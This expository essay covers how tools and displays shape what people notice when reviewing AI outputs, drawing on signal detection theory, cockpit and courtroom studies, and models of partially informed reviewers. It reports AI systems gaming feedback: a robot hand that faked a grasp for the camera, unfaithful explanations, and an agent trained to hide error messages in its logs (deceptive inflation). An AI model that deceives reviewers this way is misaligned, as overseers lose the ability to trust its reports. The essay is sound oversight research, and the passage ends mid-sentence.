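# How tools and displays shape what people notice when they review AI outputs

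## What reviewers of AI outputs see and how their performance is measured

Reviewing AI outputs means checking what an AI system has produced or done, and then accepting, rejecting or correcting it. A senior radiologist, for example, checks where software has marked suspected bleeding on brain scans, and a lawyer checks tables that a program has filled in from case files. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*). Reviewers see a text, a picture or a list of steps rather than the system's workings themselves, and they can draw a wrong conclusion from what they see even when none of it is false.

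OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes training machines on people's judgements instead of a hand-written score, includes an early case. People watched video clips of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp an object and picked the better attempts. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it appeared on screen to be grasping it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the hand as hovering and attributes the failure to the human feedback.

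Researchers now call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or simply training on human feedback, and developers use it to shape the answers of chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the steps. The system acts, at first more or less at random. A rater receives two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marks one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. A second program, the reward model, then fits a score to these choices. It assumes that the rater prefers clip 1 with probability

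P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)],

where R₁ and R₂ are the scores added up over each clip. The system adjusts its behaviour to raise its predicted score, new clips go to the rater, and the cycle continues. The contractors who did the rating had a task description of one or two sentences and took three to five seconds over an average pair.

Nothing in this cycle checks whether the hand has the object. If a gripping hand and a hovering hand look alike on the screen, raters can only guess between them, and the reward model can't learn the difference from their answers. Christiano and colleagues did allow for human error by assuming that raters answer at random one time in ten. Random errors average out over hundreds of comparisons, but everyone who looked through that camera made the same mistake about the hovering hand. Later work has mathematically modeled raters who have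 only a partial view.

OpenAI's engineers handled the case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge. We can classify this fix by which part of the setup it changed. The *system* was the simulated hand and the program that moved it. The *instrument*, the tool that turns a system's behaviour into something a person can perceive, was the virtual camera with its rendering software. The *display*, what the instrument shows the reviewer, was the pair of clips. The *procedure* was the set of rules for looking: two clips at a time, a few seconds, and a fixed set of replies. The rater's *conclusion* from all this was that the hand was grasping something. The white lines changed the display. A second camera would have changed the instrument, and permission to ask for another angle would have changed the procedure. More time would probably have helped little, because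 looking longer at a flat picture does not supply the missing depth.

Gaube and colleagues name three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant cue must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. The robot hand's raters did not have the cue available to them. Many newer displays show the cue, but reviewers overlook or misread it.

### What reviewers look at now

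Most of the displays in current research come from language models, which are programs that generate text. The simplest display is the answer itself. Many models also write a *reasoning text*, the step-by-step working that comes before the answer. A model that works as an agent also takes actions, such as opening web pages, editing files and running code. Its reviewer usually gets an *action log*, a record of those steps that can be long. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that participants using one verbose action log missed small errors that had large effects.

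Other displays concern what happens inside a model. A *saliency map* colours the parts of an input, such as regions of an X-ray, that supposedly mattered most to the output. Researchers also inspect lists and diagrams of a model's *features* to infer what it was computing. A feature is a pattern of activity in the network that researchers have linked to some concept.

An explanation is *faithful* when it matches what actually produced the output, whether or not the output is correct. Suppose a model turns down a loan application because of the applicant's postcode and then writes that the income was too low. The explanation is unfaithful even if the income really is too low and the refusal is justified. A model's account of its own checking can also be unfaithful. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies texts in which a model writes that it consulted sources and verified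 its recommendation, and points out that such a text need not record anything the model did. When raters see explanations during training on human feedback, the training rewards explanations that convince the raters, whether or not those explanations are faithful.

### Hits, false alarms, sensitivity and response bias

To test whether a display helps reviewers, experimenters need outputs whose quality they already know, so they often plant the errors themselves. A wrong output that the reviewer flags as wrong is a *hit*, and one the reviewer accepts is a *miss*. Researchers call the habit of accepting wrong outputs *overreliance*. A correct output that the reviewer flags is a *false alarm*. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs flagged.

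The two rates have to be read together, and signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, gives a way to do it. Each output leaves the reviewer with some impression of wrongness. Wrong outputs make a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the reviewer flags whatever passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors and also condemns more good work. As Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain, only a smaller overlap lets hits rise while false alarms fall. The theory therefore uses two measures:

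d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point below which that proportion of the standard bell curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(5%) is −1.64 and z(95%) is +1.64. *Sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the average impression that wrong outputs make and the average that correct ones make. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell them apart. *Response bias*, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two averages. It is positive for a reviewer who is reluctant to flag and negative for one who flags readily.

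If 20 of 100 outputs are wrong, and reviewers using display A flag 12 of the wrong outputs (60%) and 8 of the 80 correct ones (10%), d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5, and c is about +0.5. If reviewers using display B flag 16 wrong outputs (80%) and 24 correct ones (30%), d′ is 0.84 − (−0.52), or about 1.4, and c is about −0.2. Reviewers using B catch four more errors because they flag more readily, but they are no better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. Their d′ is slightly lower, though with only 20 wrong outputs a gap that small could easily be chance. Reviewers using A could also have caught 16 errors by lowering their threshold for flagging, and under the assumptions of signal detection theory they would have raised about 20 false alarms instead of 24.

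The percentage of correct verdicts is a poor substitute for these measures. It is 84% for A and 72% for B, which makes B look much worse, but a reviewer who accepted everything without reading it would score 80%. Most of A's lead comes from its reviewers' reluctance to flag, which raises their score because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones four to one. B leads to 4 fewer misses than A but 16 more false alarms, so it is the better display for an organisation where a miss does more than four times the damage of a false alarm.

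The distinction between sensitivity and response bias also matters for choosing a remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. This is usually because their response bias changes, and remedies that work for that would fail if their sensitivity were declining. In radiology, researchers found that doctors sometimes classified the same X-ray differently partly because their response biases differed. Radiologists were then told to go through all the images with a low threshold and afterwards re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one.

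Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the same framework for people who oversee AI. They extend it to unfair outputs, but only if someone first chooses a standard of fairness, because without one no one can determine which flags are hits.

In recent experiments, either sensitivity or response bias changed without a clear change in the other. Chen and colleagues had five language models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. When the experimenters attached longer accounts of how carefully an assistant had verified its choice, the models still detected at least 99.3% of planted errors, but the most susceptible model's false alarms rose from 58% to 96% of the correct recommendations. These models always had the evidence against each bad recommendation in front of them, so human reviewers facing better-hidden errors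 may behave differently. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that training analysts to spot AI-generated images raised their sensitivity (d′) by 0.36, with no significant change in response bias (c).

Both formulas assume that the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, which researchers can't test with yes-or-no verdicts alone. A rate of 0% or 100% has an infinite z, so researchers commonly add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of wrong and correct outputs before calculating the rates. The definitions of hits and false alarms also vary. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means accepting correct advice and a false alarm means accepting incorrect advice, so a high false-alarm rate indicates overreliance, whereas in the usage above it indicates excessive suspicion. Some researchers also define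 c without the minus sign.

### Confidence, preference and speed

Experimenters often record how confident reviewers were, which display they liked and how long they took. These measures are easy to collect, but *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can differ widely from accuracy. In the study, 162 members of the public checked AI-extracted answers about three science articles, and about 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group checked the answers against the full article, a second against the three passages that a search program ranked as most relevant, and a third against an explanation from a language model instructed to justify the answer.

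| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Hit rate (approximate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate (approximate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| d′ (approximate) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| c (approximate) | +0.4 | +0.1 | +1.2 |

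The last four rows are calculated from the group averages above them. Accuracy and acceptance both count the correct answers that people accepted. Accuracy also counts the wrong answers they rejected, while acceptance counts the wrong answers they accepted, so the difference between the two measures gives the hit rate.

A company that looked only at speed, confidence and overall accuracy would have picked the AI explanation. It was the fastest display, people were as confident with it as with the others, and the small differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Yet people who used it caught only about 40% of the errors, compared with roughly three-quarters for those who had the full article. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones seems to have changed little, but they had become very reluctant to call an answer wrong. They also put more trust in the AI that had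 supplied the answers, rating it 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.1 among readers of the full article, although they trusted the explanations no more than those readers trusted the article. Professional checkers with a stake in the result might have been harder to sway.

The three passages saved reviewers almost 13 seconds per judgement without lowering their hit rate, which is a real gain for anyone with thousands of answers to check. Irons and colleagues could show this only because they measured both speed and hit rate.

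Reviewers' confidence is an unreliable guide because they base it on the display itself. The people rating the robot hand saw what looked like a grasp, and nothing on the screen showed that depth information was missing. Preference is also unreliable, because people tend to like what spares them effort, and catching an error can take effort. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), people received AI advice about the carbohydrates in food. Those who trusted and liked their version of the system more tended to perform worse. When the advice was wrong, those who found the task more demanding did better at identifying the source of the carbohydrates.

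Tools for overseeing agents have also made review more efficient without clearly making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes a redesigned display that helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *HANSEL* (2026), a tool that shows reviewers the evidence behind a web agent's answer, made checking more efficient. Accuracy was somewhat higher with the tool (82.1% vs. 75.0%), but the difference was not statistically significant. When the agent's answer was wrong, people using the tool still submitted a wrong answer about a third of the time.

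## Studies of people thinking with instruments

*Distributed cognition* is an approach to studying thinking that treats people and their tools as one information-processing system. Its researchers study work in places such as aircraft cockpits and ships' bridges, where people rarely solve a problem entirely in their heads and instead read dials, fill in forms, make marks and talk to one another. The classic studies in this field and its neighbours date from the 1990s. Their subjects were pilots, students and jurors rather than reviewers of AI, but the studies explain how the form of a display can make one judgement easy and leave another hard.

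### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

Psychologists usually ask how one person takes in information, stores it and uses it. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins asked the same questions about an airliner's cockpit, treating the two pilots, their instruments and their paperwork as a single unit. Much of what happens in this unit can be observed directly, unlike what happens inside a pilot's head, because an observer can see a card, a dial and a lever and hear what the pilots tell each other. Hutchins followed one piece of information from one medium to the next, noting what someone had to do to transfer it.

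Hutchins, a licensed pilot, had observed more than 100 airline flights from the cockpit. He also drew on operations manuals and recordings of crews in simulators. He wrote what he calls a "somewhat stylized account" of a routine that nearly every crew follows on every flight, not a record of one landing.

The routine exists because a wing that suits fast flight cannot hold an airliner up at low speed. As the plane slows to land, the crew extends panels called slats and flaps, which enlarge the wing. Each wing setting has a minimum safe speed, below which the plane comes too close to a stall, a sudden loss of lift that is very dangerous near the ground. Extending the panels much too early puts a heavy load on them, so the crew has to match each setting to the right speed fairly precisely. The right speeds depend on the plane's weight.

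On the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, the jet in Hutchins's account, the work starts 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when the pilots still have time. The pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from the fuel panel, for example 121,600 pounds. A booklet has a card for every 2,000-pound step in weight, and the pilot opens it to the card for 122,000 pounds. The card lists the minimum speed for each wing setting, including 227 knots with everything retracted, 177 with the slats out, and 152 with the flaps also at 15 degrees. It also gives a landing speed of 128 knots. The pilot can look up all these speeds by weight without calculating them.

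The pilot then props up the booklet where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud. Each pilot has an airspeed dial with four small black markers, called speed bugs, that slide around its rim. Both pilots set their markers to 227, 177, 152 and 128. Ten to fifteen minutes later the plane begins to slow, and the needle on each dial moves anticlockwise towards the first marker. As the needle gets close, the pilot who is flying calls out the next wing setting, and the other pilot moves a lever to the matching label.

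With the markers, a pilot only has to see whether the needle has reached a mark, instead of recalling the number 227, reading the needle's position on the scale and comparing the two numbers. The markers divide the dial into regions, and a trained pilot sees each region as a wing setting. Pilots still have to remember which setting belongs to which marker, but they no longer need to keep the speeds in mind. Hutchins therefore objects to calling the markers a memory aid, because they give the pilot a different and easier task without improving the pilot's memory. In his account, the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds.

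A fifth marker, the orange "salmon bug", shows the target speed on the final approach. The pilot who is not flying must speak up whenever the plane is more than five knots too fast or too slow. That pilot can check this without subtracting, because the base of the salmon bug happens to cover about ten knots of the scale. If the needle points at any part of the base, the speed is within the limit. Nobody designed the marker for this purpose. An engineer who had written the specifications for a Boeing dial told Hutchins that these did not even fix the width of the base. The draughtsmen had drawn it wide enough to find easily and narrow enough not to hide more than one large tick mark. When the speed strays outside the limit, the monitoring pilot calls out something like "five knots fast", and the pilot at the controls hears it while watching the runway.

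Before landing, each pilot compares his or her own markers with the other pilot's and with the card, which should expose a misplaced marker. But if the first pilot opened the booklet at the wrong card, the markers on both dials will match that card and all the speeds will be wrong. To catch that mistake, someone has to compare the weight on the card with the weight on the fuel panel, which is only a few inches above the card's usual place. A reviewer of AI outputs can face the same problem. If a summary, a timeline and a highlighted log all come from one faulty record, their agreement is no evidence that the record is right.

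### Puzzles with the same rules and different objects

Hutchins describes how the markers change a pilot's task, but he did not measure how much easier they make it. Measuring that requires comparing two versions of a task that differ only in form. For example, 73 × 27 is much easier to work out than LXXIII × XXVII, although the numbers are the same. Zhang and Norman call this the representational effect in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks* (1994), and they studied it with variations on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

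In their variations, the player has to move three objects of different sizes among three places, following three rules:

1. Move only one object at a time.
2. Move an object only to a place where it will be the largest.
3. Move an object only if it is the largest in its present place.

In one version the objects were oranges on plates, and players had to memorise all three rules. In another they were rings on poles. Players could not take a ring off a pole while another ring sat on top of it, so they could not break rule 3. The last version used cups full of coffee. Breaking rule 2 meant putting a small cup on top of a larger one, which would spill coffee, and breaking rule 3 meant moving a cup with another standing on it, which players could not do. They therefore had to memorise only rule 1. The three puzzles are mathematically identical, with the same 27 possible arrangements, the same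 permitted moves and a shortest solution of seven moves.

Eighteen undergraduates solved all three versions in varying order. They took the most time, moves and errors to solve the oranges version, and they found the coffee cups easiest. The difference between oranges and cups was statistically significant on all three measures. Results for the rings fell in between. Players made significantly fewer errors with the rings than with the oranges, but no other difference involving the rings was significant. Every error broke a rule that the player had to remember. Few players could state the rules that the coffee cups had enforced, even though they had just followed them.

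Zhang and Norman suggest two reasons for the result. Players who have to keep rules in mind have less capacity left for planning, and they must check each move mentally instead of by looking. The cups also seem to have led players to a good strategy, getting the smallest object to its final place first. Players did this in 16 of 18 games with cups, compared with 11 of 18 with oranges and 10 of 18 with rings. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this strategy from that of the lighter load on memory, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from each.

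In another experiment, 36 students memorised the same three rules. A player needed to know how an object ranked against the others and which of three states it was in, and the researchers varied whether size, colour or position showed each fact. For both facts, students were faster and made fewer errors with position than with size or colour, which did not differ significantly from each other. This fits Hutchins's account of the airspeed dial, which shows speed as a position.

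Such effects can be large. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, people who could manipulate the objects directly solved a disguised Tower of Hanoi puzzle in half the time that others needed with paper and pencil. In Zhang and Norman's puzzles, though, every rule the objects enforced was correct. Players would presumably have followed a wrong rule just as smoothly if the cups had enforced it.

### Professional vision

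Pilots see regions on an airspeed dial because someone has taught them to. In *Professional Vision*, the linguistic anthropologist Charles Goodwin (1994) describes three practices through which people teach one another to see in this way. *Coding* sorts what people see into a profession's categories. *Highlighting* marks part of a scene so that it stands out. The third is making representations, such as maps, charts and enlarged photographs.

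Goodwin filmed students at an archaeological dig. To record the colour of soil, a student wets a sample on a trowel and holds it behind the holes in a Munsell chart, a book of standard colour patches. The patches are glossy, unlike soil, and many samples fall between two patches, so students who look at the same soil can disagree. The finished form shows one colour category but not the students' doubt about it. A review form that offers only "correct" and "incorrect" also leaves out the reviewer's doubt.

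Highlighting can be as simple as scratching a line in the ground. When an archaeologist spots the faint stain left by a wooden post that rotted away centuries ago, they draw a line around it with a trowel. The line lets colleagues see the post hole too, but it also makes them more inclined to believe that one is there. Words alone are often not enough to show someone what to look for. When a professor told a student to take measurements wherever the slope changed, the student understood the instruction but could not find the places until the professor pointed to them.

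Goodwin's other case is the trial of four Los Angeles police officers in 1992. A bystander had filmed officers beating Rodney King, a Black motorist, with metal batons after stopping him for speeding. The prosecutors in the first trial treated the tape as objective evidence that needed no explanation. The defence lawyers used the same tape as their main evidence and taught the jury a way to watch it.

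The defense began by coding the beating in terms of police training, which allowed officers to increase force against an aggressive suspect and required them to reduce it when the suspect cooperated. One expert witness divided the beating into ten separate uses of force, with periods of "assessment" between them, so that a further blow counted as the end of a "de-escalation". Jurors watching the tape in these terms had to decide whether King's movements were aggressive, and the officers' conduct moved into the background. Another expert, Sergeant Charles Duke, put a finger on the screen to show where King, lying face down, had bent a leg and begun to raise his hips, which Duke classed as the beginning of aggression. When the prosecutor asked whether it was also a concern that an officer had stepped on the back of King's neck, Duke said it was not.

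The defence also made a new display from a moment near the start of the tape, when King runs towards the officers. The picture is dark and out of focus, and the moment passes quickly. A defence lawyer cropped and enlarged single frames, set them side by side on a board more than a metre long, and covered them with clear sheets on which thick white lines traced the outline of King's body. The jurors could now study the run for as long as they liked, but the officers, who were outside the lines, were easy to overlook.

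The jury acquitted the officers. A year later, the officers faced a federal trial for violating King's civil rights, and the prosecutors gave the new jury another way to interpret the tape. They argued that King's leg jerked because a baton had just hit it, and they pointed out officers who stood by casually, as if they saw no danger. This jury convicted two of the four officers.

Goodwin credits the convictions to these new ways of seeing the tape, which is plausible but hard to establish from two trials. The second trial also had different jurors and charges, included testimony from King, and followed the unrest that the first verdict set off in Los Angeles. The first jurors, for their part, may have acquitted without seeing aggression on the tape. One of them explained that the court had told them to choose innocence whenever two explanations were reasonable. In signal detection terms,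 the court had set a high threshold for convicting, so the defence only had to make its reading of the tape reasonable. The verdict alone therefore doesn't show how far the coding and the white lines changed what the jurors saw.

The white lines that OpenAI's engineers added to the robot-hand scene gave raters information that the picture had lacked. The lawyer's lines added no information to the tape and worked by drawing attention to one man and away from the others. People looking at a highlighted display may find it hard to tell whether a highlight is adding information or only directing their attention.

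### Operator and machine as one system

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who studied how people run complex machinery, reached a view close to Hutchins's. Since the early 1980s they have argued that designers should treat an operator and a machine as one *joint cognitive system* and judge it by how well it keeps a process under control. Control-room accidents had made this design question urgent. Engineers more commonly designed the machine first and then asked whether the operator could cope with it.

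Hutchins traces the path of information through a cockpit, while Hollnagel and Woods focus more on how the whole system copes when conditions change. *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)* presents Hutchins's study as an advance on research into individual pilots, but argues that it still does not describe the cockpit as a joint system.

On this view, a reviewer's sensitivity (d′) measures the reviewer and the display together. The same lawyer might tell good AI-filled tables from bad ones with a d′ of 2 when the source documents are on the same screen, and with a d′ of 1 when they are in another program. An organisation that tests its reviewers with one display and then gives them another therefore does not know how well they will perform.

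### Are tools part of thinking?

Some philosophers go further than Hollnagel and Woods and hold that a person's mind can literally extend into a notebook or a calculator. Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, argue that it does not. They give the example of multiplying 347 by 957. Someone doing this mentally has to remember each carried digit and keep the columns apart, while on paper the digits and columns stay visible. According to Adams and Aizawa, the thinking still happens in the brain, which uses the paper as a tool. They name Hutchins among those whose work lends support to the opposite view, because he describes cognition as creating and transforming representations, and charts and dials contain many representations.

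Adams and Aizawa base their case on two arguments. The first is that a close causal link between a brain and a notebook does not make the notebook part of a thought. They call the mistake of assuming otherwise the coupling-constitution fallacy, and *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head* illustrates it with a thermostat. The metal strip inside it expands and contracts with the temperature of the room, but nobody concludes that the strip's expansion extends into the room. The second argument is that thinking involves content that does not depend on convention. A thought about a cat is about a cat without any agreement among people, whereas the figure 227 on a speed card means a speed only because people have agreed on what numerals and cards mean.

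In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse the philosopher Andy Clark, a leading defender of the extended mind, of a fallacy. They mock his view as implying that a pencil thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Clark replies that a single neuron does not think either, and that what matters is whether something belongs to a larger system that does. A causal link is not enough to make a tool part of such a system. The tool must be reliably at hand, its contents must be easy to get at, and its user must accept them more or less automatically, as people accept their own memories. The dispute has continued, and Piredda (2017), for example, defends the extended mind in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*.

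The condition of automatic acceptance is hard to reconcile with review. A reviewer who trusted an AI-written summary as readily as a memory would meet the condition but miss the summary's errors. The speed markers are less of a problem because the pilots set them themselves and then check them against the card.

An account of displays can leave this dispute open because it depends only on the weaker claim that the form of a display changes which judgements are easy. Adams and Aizawa accept that claim. They write that a person with pencil and paper uses "a different set of cognitive capacities" from a person calculating mentally, and they do not object to research on how people interact with tools. The philosopher Wheeler describes a middle position, the embedded view, on which intelligent behaviour regularly depends on props in the environment but the thinking does not extend into them. Whichever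 of these views is correct, a pilot with speed bugs compares positions instead of numbers, and players make fewer errors with coffee cups than with oranges.

### Predictions for the review of AI outputs

Distributed cognition predicts that reviewers will do best on questions they can answer by looking. Suppose an AI agent may spend up to $200 on office supplies, and its action log lists 40 purchases. A reviewer with only the log has to add up the prices and remember the limit. If the display shows the total as a bar next to a line at $200, the reviewer can see at once whether the agent overspent. Payment software that blocks any purchase that would take the total over $200 would work like the coffee cups, and the reviewer would not need to check the total. Hutchins's web page at UC San Diego describes a cockpit display built on the similar principle that conceptually important distinctions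 should be easy to perceive. The theory also fits the finding by Irons and colleagues that people checked AI answers faster, and caught no fewer errors, when they had three relevant passages and did not have to search a whole article.

The same reasoning predicts new errors. The bar makes the total easy to judge but doesn't show that the agent bought the wrong printer ink, and a reviewer satisfied with the total may never read the list. If someone sets the line at $2,000 by mistake, every reviewer who relies on it will approve overspending quickly and confidently. Labels can mislead too. A log entry such as "checked the supplier's terms" codes the step before the reviewer examines it, much as the word "de-escalation" coded a pause between blows for the jury. Highlighting should help reviewers find errors inside the marked area but make them more likely to miss errors outside it. Experimenters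 can test this with saliency maps by planting errors in both places.

Ethnography, the close observation of people at work, can suggest such predictions but cannot show how large the effects are. Hutchins never saw a crew fail to work out and set its speeds, and he did not compare crews with and without speed bugs, so his study gives no estimate of how many errors these markers prevent. Its strength is that it records details an experimenter would probably not have thought to test, such as the pilots' use of the salmon bug's width.

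The theory does not supply the missing numbers either. In the 1990s Scaife and Rogers complained that researchers had no principled way to predict the value of new kinds of graphics, such as animation. Prediction is especially hard when a display makes one part of a task easier and hides another, because the net result depends on which errors occur and how often. For example, the AI explanations that Irons and colleagues tested made checking faster but led people to miss more errors. An observer would have seen the speed, but could have counted the missed errors only if they already knew which answers were wrong.

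## Models of a reviewer with a partial view, and training experiments

Researchers who build a mathematical model of review know which outputs are wrong, because they decide that themselves. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a reviewer who sees only part of what an AI system does, and whose judgements then train the system. The reviewer reasons sensibly from what is on the screen but lacks information, much like the people who rated the simulated robot hand.

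### What training rewards when the reviewer sees only part

In the model, s is the true course of events, such as each command an agent ran and its result. The reviewer sees only an observation, o, such as a log. The reviewer uses o to form a belief, B(s|o), which gives a probability to each course of events that might have produced the log. The true return, G(s), measures how much the reviewer would value s if they knew everything that happened.

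A reviewer who cannot see s has to score the log instead, by averaging over the events that might have produced it. If o(s) is the log that s produces, this score is

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′|o(s)) · G(s′), summed over every possible course of events s′.

The reviewer then compares pairs of logs and picks the one with the higher score, with some random error, as in Christiano and colleagues' method. Standard training on human feedback treats these choices as if the reviewer had seen everything. Lang and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons, such training favours the behaviour with the highest average G_obs, even if another behaviour has a higher average G.

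One of their examples, slightly simplified, shows how the two can differ. An agent tries to install software, and the installation fails. This outcome is worth −5 to the reviewer if the error message is visible, and −6 if the agent hid it by running the installation with an extra instruction that discards error messages. Doing nothing is worth 0.

An agent that does nothing leaves an empty log, and so does an agent that fails and hides the error. Suppose that a reviewer who sees an empty log gives probability p to "nothing was done" and 1 − p to a hidden failure. The reviewer's score for the empty log is then

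p × 0 + (1 − p) × (−6) = −6(1 − p).

Hiding the error looks better than showing it when −6(1 − p) > −5, or p > 1/6. Showing it looks better only if the reviewer is more than five-sixths sure that an empty log conceals a failure. At p = 1/2, the reviewer scores a hidden failure at −3, which is 3 above its true value of −6. The same reviewer also gives −3 to an agent that did nothing, which is 3 below its true value of 0.

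The agent's choice becomes more realistic if the installation can also succeed. Suppose a success is worth 10 and always appears in the log. The table compares a fairly trusting reviewer (p = 50%) and an installation that works half the time with a suspicious reviewer (p = 10%) and an installation that works one time in ten.

| Agent's behaviour | Trusting reviewer: true average | Trusting reviewer: average score | Suspicious reviewer: true average | Suspicious reviewer: average score |
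|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −3.0 | 0 | −5.4 |
| Install, show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Install, hide errors | 2.0 | 3.5 | −4.4 | −3.9 |

The best agent for the trusting reviewer would install the software and show any errors, but training produces one that hides them. The best agent for the suspicious reviewer would leave the software alone, but training produces one that attempts an installation that will almost certainly fail, because even a visible failure scores better than an empty log.

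### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two errors for each course of events:

- overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

They then compare a system's behaviour with a reference behaviour, and call it *deceptive inflation* if both the average overestimation error and the average score G_obs are higher than under the reference. The agent that hides errors from the trusting reviewer fits this definition. Half its attempts fail, and the reviewer overestimates each failure by 3, so the average overestimation error is 1.5, compared with 0 for the agent that shows errors. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

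*Overjustification* means that the average underestimation error and the true average return are both lower than under the reference. The suspicious reviewer's agent meets this definition because it removes an underestimation error of 5.4 but lowers the true average return by 3.5. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, which keeps the adviser well informed but leaves no time to plan the next steps.

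Their central result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that each course of events always produces the same observation. Take one behaviour that is truly best but does not have the highest average score, and another that has the highest average score but is not truly best. Relative to the truly best behaviour, the top-scoring one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is simple bookkeeping. For any behaviour,

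average G_obs − average G = average E⁺ − average E⁻.

Switching from the truly best behaviour to the top-scoring one raises G_obs and lowers G, so the left side increases. The right side must increase too, which means E⁺ must rise or E⁻ must fall. A rise in E⁺ together with the higher score is deceptive inflation, and a fall in E⁻ together with the lower true return is overjustification.

The theorem does not give the size of the harm or how often the best-looking behaviour differs from the best one. It also has an exception. If the reviewer knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly, average G_obs equals average G. In the installation example, such a reviewer would know that this agent always attempts the installation, so they would read every empty log as a hidden failure and score it −6. Real reviewers rarely know a system that well, particularly while training is still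 changing it.

The right level of suspicion also depends on the software. In another of the paper's examples, the installer reports only errors, so a successful installation produces no output. Training with an overly trusting reviewer produces an agent that skips the installation and lets the reviewer mistake the lack of output for success. If the reviewer is overly suspicious, the agent instead learns to print long messages that the reviewer doesn't want to read.

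Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by training small agents on the choices of a simulated reviewer. In the hidden-error example, the agents switched between hiding and showing errors exactly as predicted. In the silent-installer example, they mostly did so, with four exceptions. These simulations confirm the calculations but cannot show how real people interpret an empty log.

### When feedback still reveals what the reviewer values

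Standard training goes wrong in the example by attaching the score of −3 to what the agent did, when the reviewer was really scoring a mixture of two possibilities. A developer who knew the reviewer's belief could correct for this. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when the correction succeeds. They assume that people think in terms of *features*, meaning here general properties such as "the installation failed", and not in terms of complete sequences of events. (The word has a different meaning in research on the insides of neural networks.) Each feature i has a value Rᵢ to the reviewer, and

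G(s) = Σ λᵢ(s) · Rᵢ

score(o) = Σ εᵢ(o) · Rᵢ

where λᵢ(s) is how far feature i is truly present and εᵢ(o) is how far the reviewer believes it is present after seeing o.

The hidden-error example needs two features, "failed" and "hid the error". After a visible error, the reviewer believes (1, 0) and gives a score of −5, so a failure is worth −5. After an empty log, a reviewer with p = 1/2 believes (½, ½) and gives a score of −3. Half the value of a failure plus half the value of hiding is therefore −3, which makes hiding worth −1. A hidden failure is actually (1, 1), so its value is −6. The same feedback taught the agent to hide errors, but it yields the correct value when combined with the right model of the reviewer's belief.

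In general, feedback determines the return of every course of events if the true feature list of each is a weighted sum of the lists that the reviewer believes after different observations. In the example, (1, 1) is twice (½, ½). If the developer knows nothing in advance about the reviewer's values, this condition is also necessary. It fails for a reviewer with p = 1, who never suspects hiding. That reviewer believes (0, 0) after an empty log and scores it 0, so no amount of such feedback can reveal that they dislike hidden errors.

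Lang and colleagues had already found a less obvious failure, in which feedback doesn't determine what the reviewer values. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. If these two kinds of success might differ in value, the feedback reveals only their average value, weighted by how likely the reviewer thinks each one is. The feedback therefore fits a reviewer who strongly prefers success with errors hidden just as well as one who is indifferent, and a system that infers the wrong preference may learn to hide errors again. In four simulated settings where standard training missed the best behaviour, training that accounted for the reviewer's belief found it in three. The researchers attributed one of the three to luck because the feedback there was still ambiguous. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the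 reviewer's belief cause only small mistakes about the reviewer's values.

In practice, nobody has a list of a real reviewer's features and beliefs. Lang and Forré show that a developer doesn't need the exact list if a richer set of features can be translated into the reviewer's. They suggest taking that richer set from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they did not test this.

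### Blackwell's ordering and the value of a summary

Developers can also change the display. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every purpose. Suppose that someone can produce display Y from display X alone, by deleting, rewording or regrouping its contents or even by adding random mistakes. In symbols,

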